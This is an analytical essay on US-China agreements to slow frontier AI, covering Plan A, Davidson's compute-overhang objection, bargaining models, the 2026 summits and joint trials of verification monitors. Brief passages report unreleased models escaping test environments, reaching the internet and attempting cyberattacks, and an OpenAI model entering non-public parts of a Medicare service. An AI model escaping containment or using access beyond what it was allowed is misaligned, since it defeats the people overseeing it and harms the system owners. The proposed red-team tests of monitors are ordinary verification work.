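Alexander's examples of political decay come from nuclear arms control. START, signed in 1991, and its successor New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for about three decades, with a short gap between them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect in January 2016.

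How long these deals lasted varied widely, and there are too few cases to estimate a yearly rate of collapse. As an illustration, a deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 57% chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 but only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. At 2% a year, those chances are 80% and 55%. Plan A would also have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and a new president might not share the fears that led to the deal.

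The nuclear treaties START and New START left each side with enough weapons to destroy the other, so neither could expect a quick victory when the limits ended. An AI deal would lack this advantage. If it ended before alignment was solved, both sides might think that the next few months would decide the outcome of their competition.

A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion is more hopeful about long pauses. He thinks the world might change as much over the next century as Europe has since 1926, becoming more peaceful and democratic, and that friendly powers could then slowly restart AI development. That is possible, but Europe fought the Second World War during that period, and a deal that depends on relations improving also has to last through the years when they are bad.

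#### A covert project catching up

A covert project could also continue for longer than the parties are willing to keep the arrangement. In the simple model used earlier, such a project would take anywhere from under three years to forty years to reach an intelligence explosion, and governments would not know which figure applied. They could gain time by making the arrangement before AI can automate AI research, because a covert project would then start further from an intelligence explosion.

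#### When less compute does more

A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker each year because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. The time this takes is easy to calculate. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, it improves by a factor k in

years = ln k / ln g

The second column below shows how long it would be before a run of 10²² FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows without approval, could match what a run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

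| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²² FLOP achieves what 10²⁴ does today | Years until 100 chips can do the work of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 | 51 |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 23 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2 | 4 |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimated gain of three times a year. Their ban on research into better training methods is meant to move the world towards the top rows, where a halt of decades would be feasible. The last column shows roughly when verification would stop working. Once 100 chips could train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have to search every university and office building. Alexander expects cheap measures to slow these gains somewhat, but thinks stopping them entirely could require authoritarian-seeming interventions or a general slowdown in economic progress.

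Recent evidence suggests that the pace of AI progress can change suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the losses OpenAI has published. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

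Loss also falls when developers use more chips or better data, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these causes, so they do not show that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts.

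gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of chips. If so, the recent pace partly reflects catching up and may not last.

Even so, any acceleration that comes from better methods weakens a fixed threshold. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, then after two years a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. Reviewing the threshold every five years would be far too slow. The draft allows governments to lower it at any time, but each cut would bring more harmless projects under the rules, and officials would have to agree on it without an exact measure of how much algorithms had improved. Plan A avoids some of this trouble by limiting what models can do, though governments would still have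 to find covert projects that needed fewer and fewer chips.

### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Davidson objects, in a piece published by Forethought, that Plan A would halt most software progress around 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, but let compute keep growing. If the deal then collapsed, the extra compute would make the explosion far faster than the one the deal had prevented. If gw is right, OpenAI's recent progress is a small example of what can happen when research and chips accumulate before anyone can fully use them.

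Davidson's calculation starts with growth rates from one of Plan A's supplements. From 2030 to 2033, the world's compute grows by a factor of 10⁰·⁷, or about five, each year. Over three years, it grows by a factor of 10²·¹, or about 126, which Davidson rounds to 100. He then assumes one more year at that rate and six slower years at 10⁰·², which multiply compute by another 10¹·⁹, or about 79. He rounds this to 100 as well, so by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

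The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The speed-up is therefore

5 raised to the power log₁₀(growth in compute)

A 100-fold increase is two factors of ten, so a collapse in 2033 would lead to an explosion 5² = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. A 10,000-fold increase is four factors of ten, so a collapse in 2040 would lead to one 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

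The 2040 figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The supplement gives a range of 10⁰·¹ to 10⁰·³ for yearly growth in the later years, which would make the speed-up between about 240 and 1,600 times. If each tenfold increase in compute only tripled the speed, the explosion would be 9 times as fast in 2033 and 81 times as fast in 2040.

Some steps also cannot be sped up with more chips. A researcher may have to wait for a long training run to finish before designing the next one, or for a factory to deliver a part. If a share s of the original year is waiting time that compute cannot shorten, and the rest goes k times as fast, the explosion takes s + (1 − s)/k years.

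| Share of the year that compute cannot shorten | Length after a collapse in 2033 | Length after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

Small delays hardly change the result for 2033 but greatly change the one for 2040. Governments that could detect and stop a breakout within a week would have time to act if 5% of the work could not be sped up, but would probably fail if all of it could. Davidson's figure of a single day is therefore best read as a worst case. But even the longest time in the table is about seven weeks, which leaves little time for diplomacy.

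Published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous would accumulate along with compute, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also get enough compute to start a very fast intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear. Davidson also worries that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in both compute and algorithms. If the race then resumed with everyone's data centres intact, he thinks China might win it.

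#### When the extra risk would be worth taking

How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Let r be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, h the risk if the deal holds, c the risk if it collapses, and p the chance that it collapses. The deal reduces the overall risk if

p × c + (1 − p) × h < r

With invented values for the risks, the largest acceptable chance of collapse varies widely:

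| Risk without a deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if it collapses | The deal helps if its chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 50% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% | 80% | 62% |
| 99% | 2% | 100% | 99% |

A 17% chance of collapse over 11 years is about 1.6% a year, which would be a demanding standard for any agreement between rivals. A 62% chance is about 8% a year. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race is nearly certain to end in extinction can reasonably accept Plan A's extra compute, while someone who puts the risk at 10% should want much stronger evidence that the deal would hold. Davidson makes the same point without numbers, though he describes himself as sympathetic to the plan overall.

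#### The authors' replies

Davidson had raised this problem when he read a draft of Plan A. The plan's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would remove most of the extra compute if the deal failed, provided governments were willing to carry it out. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's essay among the constructive criticisms.

They also prefer progress through compute, partly because a covert project cannot copy it. Plenty of compute also lets developers run very large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read. Better algorithms might instead produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that no human can follow. Davidson accepts that progress through compute is probably safer for this reason, but he thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems.

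A reader commenting on the Forethought essay defended Plan A by arguing that international coordination can work in the short term even if it breaks down later, and that the plan acknowledges this. This is a fair defence of temporary deals in general, but it is weaker for a deal that would make its own breakdown more dangerous each year.

### Limiting compute instead

Davidson's alternative reverses the plan: governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI become more capable slowly through better software. If compute stayed the same, a collapse of the deal would cause no speed-up from extra chips. Even if compute doubled, his formula gives a speed-up of only about 1.6 times. The danger would still grow somewhat, because a country that broke the deal would start with better algorithms than the world had in 2030.

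In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, a member of Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, proposed a similar variant called Plan A*. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly, because the supply of compute would be tightly limited. He thought that in many cases this limit alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that Plan A* was one of about five plans that could compete with the published one.

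Limits on compute would also be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. Another commenter in that discussion imagined how Plan A's control of algorithms might work. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. By the time the understaffed American regulator has raised the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and the president is busy with other disputes. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He was much more confident that they could control chips and factories, because those are physical objects.

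He would go further and dismantle the whole supply chain for advanced chips, including the machines that make them. If the deal then failed, he expected the parties to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AIs again, which would give them time to revive the deal. Plan A called this plausibly as good as its own proposal or better, but raised the concern that a small covert project would matter more in a world with so little compute. Another commenter argued that a pause is worth much less if people do not use capable AIs for research during it.

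The main weakness of Davidson's alternative is that the progress it permits would leak. Each software improvement could reach a covert project, which would then need fewer hidden chips. Davidson suggests better security, and algorithms that work well only on very large amounts of compute. Developers could also design software and chips together so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. Nobody has shown that these measures would be enough. Limits on compute would also hold back the economic growth that Plan A promises, and with it the payments meant to maintain public support.

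Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, so he would start with the one that is easier to change. If a limit on compute turned out badly, governments could build more data centres, although that would take time. If Plan A's growth in compute turned out badly, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on. His argument is strong for the first few years of a deal, when governments would know least about whether their monitoring worked. It is weaker if the compute limit has to last for decades, because by then a covert project could have collected all the software that the limit had allowed.

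## Whether the United States and China would agree

All these designs need two rival governments to sign them, and a slowdown would affect each differently. The United States would give up some of its companies' current lead, while China would gain time to catch up. As Daley argues, monitoring does little for the leader unless leads are short-lived. Neither government can be sure how long a lead would last, and they may disagree about who would win a race.

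### What each side would need from a deal

Some invented numbers show how these doubts affect the bargain. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 in total. A race carries a risk x of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. If they avoid one, the winner gets a and the loser gets the rest. A deal lowers the risk to y. A government that gives itself a chance w of winning the race should accept any deal in which its share is at least

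(1 − x) × [wa + (1 − w)(100 − a)] / (1 − y)

In the table, a deal still carries a 5% risk, and American officials give their own side an 80% chance of winning. The winner gets all 100 if its lead is decisive and 60 if it is short-lived. The results are rounded.

| Kind of lead | Risk in a race | China's estimate of its own chance | US needs at least | China needs at least | Left to bargain over |
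|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 20% | 20% | 67 | 17 | 16 |
| Decisive | 20% | 40% | 67 | 34 | Nothing |
| Short-lived | 20% | 40% | 47 | 40 | 12 |
| Decisive | 50% | 40% | 42 | 21 | 37 |

The United States and China have something to bargain over only because a deal would reduce a danger they both face. Disagreement about who would win the race leaves them less to bargain over. If the Americans give themselves an 80% chance of winning and the Chinese give themselves 40%, the estimates add up to 120%, and each side holds out for more than the other can offer. This disagreement matters less if a lead is short-lived, because less depends on winning. With those estimates, a deal is possible only if the risk in a race is above about 21% when a lead is decisive, or above about 9% when it is short-lived.

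Each side sounds confident in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also thought more American restrictions would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. Both sides have reasons to sound strong before a negotiation, so their private estimates may be closer than their public claims.

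China might also refuse terms that would be justified by its chances alone. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will never accept permanent second place, so they would back an offer with a threat to restrict trade. If Beijing insisted on a share of at least 40 regardless of its chances, the bargain in the first row of the table would also disappear.

Friedman doubts that any version of Plan A would suit both governments. The plan would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These terms might win over China, but he expects the United States to reject them for the same reason. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". Better verification can show whether a government is keeping a deal, but it cannot make the terms attractive.

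Greater fear of AI would not necessarily persuade China to agree. Friedman thinks its leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international consortium. The consortium might expose their research, constrain their armed forces and weaken the Party's authority. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls mentioning Cold War nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it suggests how a Chinese official might view arms control with a stronger rival.

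The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. By Friedman's account, it thinks the Communist Party does not yet appreciate how important superintelligence is and will change its position once the stakes are clear. The group also argues that power would not concentrate in China by default, which gives Beijing a reason to prefer a deal to a race. This is a reasonable explanation of why China, which is behind, might sign. The United States is the harder case, because its president would have to fear the race enough to give up a lead.

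Recent events could push an American president in that direction. Salib and Goldstein report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for slower frontier development, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In the model, a deal becomes possible even if only one government is alarmed. If the Americans put the risk of a race at 50% while the Chinese stay at 20%, the two sides have 24 to bargain over. But the Americans would then accept as little as 42, and a Chinese negotiator who knew this could hold out for better terms.

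The AI Futures Project considers Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", but Friedman and Timewell both report that its individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. Timewell adds that the authors consider an all-out race the most likely path, at 25–50%. Low odds do not make the plan a bad recommendation, but they strengthen the case for measures that would be useful even if nobody adopted it.

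Friedman also cites the group's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. In the earlier illustration of when a deal reduces overall risk, a 48% chance of collapse was acceptable to someone who put the risk of an unrestrained race at 50%, but far too high for someone who put it at 10%.

A working deal could become harder to keep if it allowed China to catch up. Suppose the two sides start in the first row of the table, and China then catches up until both expect even odds in a renewed race. China's minimum share would rise from 17 to 42, and it could demand better terms. Monitoring could not settle this dispute, because China might have kept every promise. American negotiators would foresee the problem before they signed.

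A lead may be worth less than either government thinks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, a country that is six months ahead in research might need years to turn its lead into economic or military power, and its rival could catch up before then. That would make the bargain more like the short-lived case in the table.

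But governments that accepted this argument might fear the race less and see less need for a deal. Kapoor and his co-authors call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and a country can improve its own resilience without a treaty. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume this would produce superintelligence. If it did, a short lead could still become decisive.

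The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that slowing AI development requires mutual self-interest, not trust between the United States and China. It also thought key groups might ignore the idea until either government called it a priority, or at least a possibility.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The 2026 talks followed a modest precedent. China Focus recounts that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

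Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but she found that Washington presented it as a package of practical deals and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

In September, the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade-talks mechanism, during a round in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also promised faster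 work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The American announcement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds the best humans. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own announcement, and the state news agency Xinhua also used "AI" in *Urgent* (2026).

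In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those topics, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

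Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Xinhua report in Chinese, gives the official Chinese account. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

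Other reports of the Shenzhen meeting went further. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese account does not use that phrase or list any specific guardrails.

The day after the meeting, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed on a human role in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" that AI makes and then to "major military actions". A rule on every decision might cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule on major actions might only require a person to approve the start of an operation. The Chinese account does not mention military AI, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge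 of military AI*). Compliance would also be hard to check, because a strike that a person ordered can look the same from outside as one that software ordered.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
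| Testing before release | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices | Not in the public summary |
| Military decisions | Bessent describes an agreement on human involvement | Human control of AI in general |
| Verification | None announced | None announced |

None of the steps the two governments have announced includes verification. Neither has promised to show the other a data centre, a training log or a model. It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it, and neither appears to have said since then that it happened. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue.

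When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence.

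Bessent saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the talks. He said the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. An incident channel is compatible with that position because the leader gives up almost nothing by agreeing to one, but a slowdown is much harder to reconcile with it.

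### Who would have to carry out a deal

Trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks, whereas an earlier round went through diplomatic and scientific channels. Fudan University in Shanghai considers this a practical advantage because the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable channel. It expects the talks to focus more on trade-related subjects such as export controls.

The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to quarrels over trade. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. George Chen, a consultant she interviewed, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start with easy subjects to build trust. Starting with easy subjects makes sense for the relationship as a whole, but it could leave AI near the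 bottom of the agenda. Trade officials would also need engineers and intelligence analysts to judge whether a monitor worked.

An American president would have limited power to carry out Plan A. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts would hear claims over property and constitutional rights, and states influence energy and construction. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but a successor could easily abandon the agreement, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. The current administration has also disagreed internally about chip restrictions. Bessent spoke of differences between the Treasury and Commerce departments before playing them down in November.

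China's government can direct companies, allocate land and electricity, and build quickly, but Friedman thinks it is much less suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure of work linked to the military, or limits on the Party's discretion that foreigners would believe. He thinks Plan A assumes that the United States can suddenly direct industry as China does and that China can become as open to auditors as the United States.

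Friedman may be too pessimistic about China, which already accepts international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical plants, like data centres, can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. But the convention bans weapons that few armies still want, and inspectors of AI data centres would get close to work both governments consider vital to their economies and armed forces.

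The two countries would also have to agree on who settles disputes. Friedman notes that a supposedly trustless system still requires the parties to trust the first declarations of compute, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that rule on disagreements. If an American monitor raised an alarm at a Chinese site tomorrow, no agreed body could decide whether the alarm was genuine.

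### From incident alerts to joint tests

Friedman prefers a gradual approach, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. His suggestions include mutual notice of important activities, joint evaluations of specific catastrophic capabilities, managed access to declared civilian data centres and conditional relief from export controls. The incident channel is the obvious place to begin because both governments have already agreed to it.

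EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government system, Beijing might suspect American intelligence. A quick alert could reduce that suspicion, especially if it included technical details that Chinese engineers could compare with their own records. Washington and Beijing would have to decide in advance whether such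 an incident was serious enough to report, and how many hours a company had to tell its own government.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Drills would help build that habit. Each government could send practice alerts at unexpected times and measure how long the other took to reach someone with the authority to act.

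Alerts about accidents could later expand to cover planned activities. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Each could check the notices against its own satellite data and build up a record of whether the other side told the truth. Daley proposes similar advance notice of large training runs, but a training run is much harder to see from space than a missile launch, so the two sides would need some access to data centres before the notices could provide much reassurance.

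#### Testing the monitors together

Scientists can work on that access before governments agree on any limits. The best precedent comes from the effort to ban nuclear tests. In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. Its members designed a system for sharing earthquake records between countries, but did not negotiate a ban. They tested the system in worldwide exercises in 1984 and 1991 and in a third that began in 1995. Governments started negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1994, and when they finished the treaty in 1996, they already had a working prototype of its seismic network.

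The group's work made a verifiable agreement possible, but it could not make governments join one. The United States and China have both signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it has never entered into force. The scientists also had about 18 years to work before the treaty negotiations began, far longer than AI researchers can count on.

A joint test of AI monitoring could start with a rack of older chips running a model that anyone can download, so that neither side would reveal secrets. American and Chinese engineers would install a monitor together and run permitted jobs to count false alarms. Each team would then try to run forbidden training without the monitor detecting it. A Chinese official might reasonably doubt an American company's claim that its monitor works, but would have less reason to doubt a Chinese team's report that it had tried to fool the monitor and failed.

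These trials could be short. If the monitor raised no alarm during 300 permitted jobs, the testers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on such jobs was below 1%. At an hour each, the jobs would take less than two weeks. Both governments would want to know the false-alarm rate, because it largely determines how far they can trust an alarm. Larger trials would have to follow, because the result might not hold in a frontier data centre, where the jobs are more varied and the owner has more ways to cheat.

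Researchers from both countries have begun working on the subject together. On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other authors. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that someone can check. For example, "neither country will develop dangerous AI" is too vague to verify, but "this data centre ran only approved models in March" is specific enough to test.

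Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based) and consider how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing and the involvement of governments and industry. The paper does not commit either government, but they could help staff a joint technical group if the governments wanted one.

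Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could slow even that. A joint trial on public models would fit his description. If it went well, each government could open one civilian data centre to the same monitor, perhaps in return for permission to buy more chips. Both could reverse that exchange if it failed. They could then negotiate limits with some evidence of whether monitoring worked.

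Progress could also stop at the small steps. A government might cite the dialogue and the incident channel as proof that it was managing the risk, and so refuse inspections. A useful test of the next meetings is therefore whether they produce a shared definition of an incident, a date for a drill or a joint trial of a monitor. Each of these would be a much smaller concession for Washington than giving up its lead.

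### Other countries' bargaining power

The United States and China could not enforce a deal by themselves. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest features, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Friedman expects these countries to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, security guarantees and profits. He objects to Plan A's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" because he thinks it assumes there would be no such conflicts.

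Taiwan is the most delicate case. Yang and Wang report that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid a major setback in relations. A crisis in Taiwan could stop the AI talks and cut inspectors off from the factories whose output they most need to count.

Countries that host data centres have influence too. The American restrictions of November cover chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, so host countries are already affected by the rivalry. They might welcome an agreement that gave them clear rules, or resist one that cost them Chinese business.

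Smaller countries can also provide neutral ground and expertise. Sweden proposed the group that developed seismic monitoring for the test ban, and Swedish scientists chaired it. A country that neither power regards as a rival could host the first joint trials of AI monitors.

Wider diplomatic efforts have so far produced few obligations. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the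 American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.
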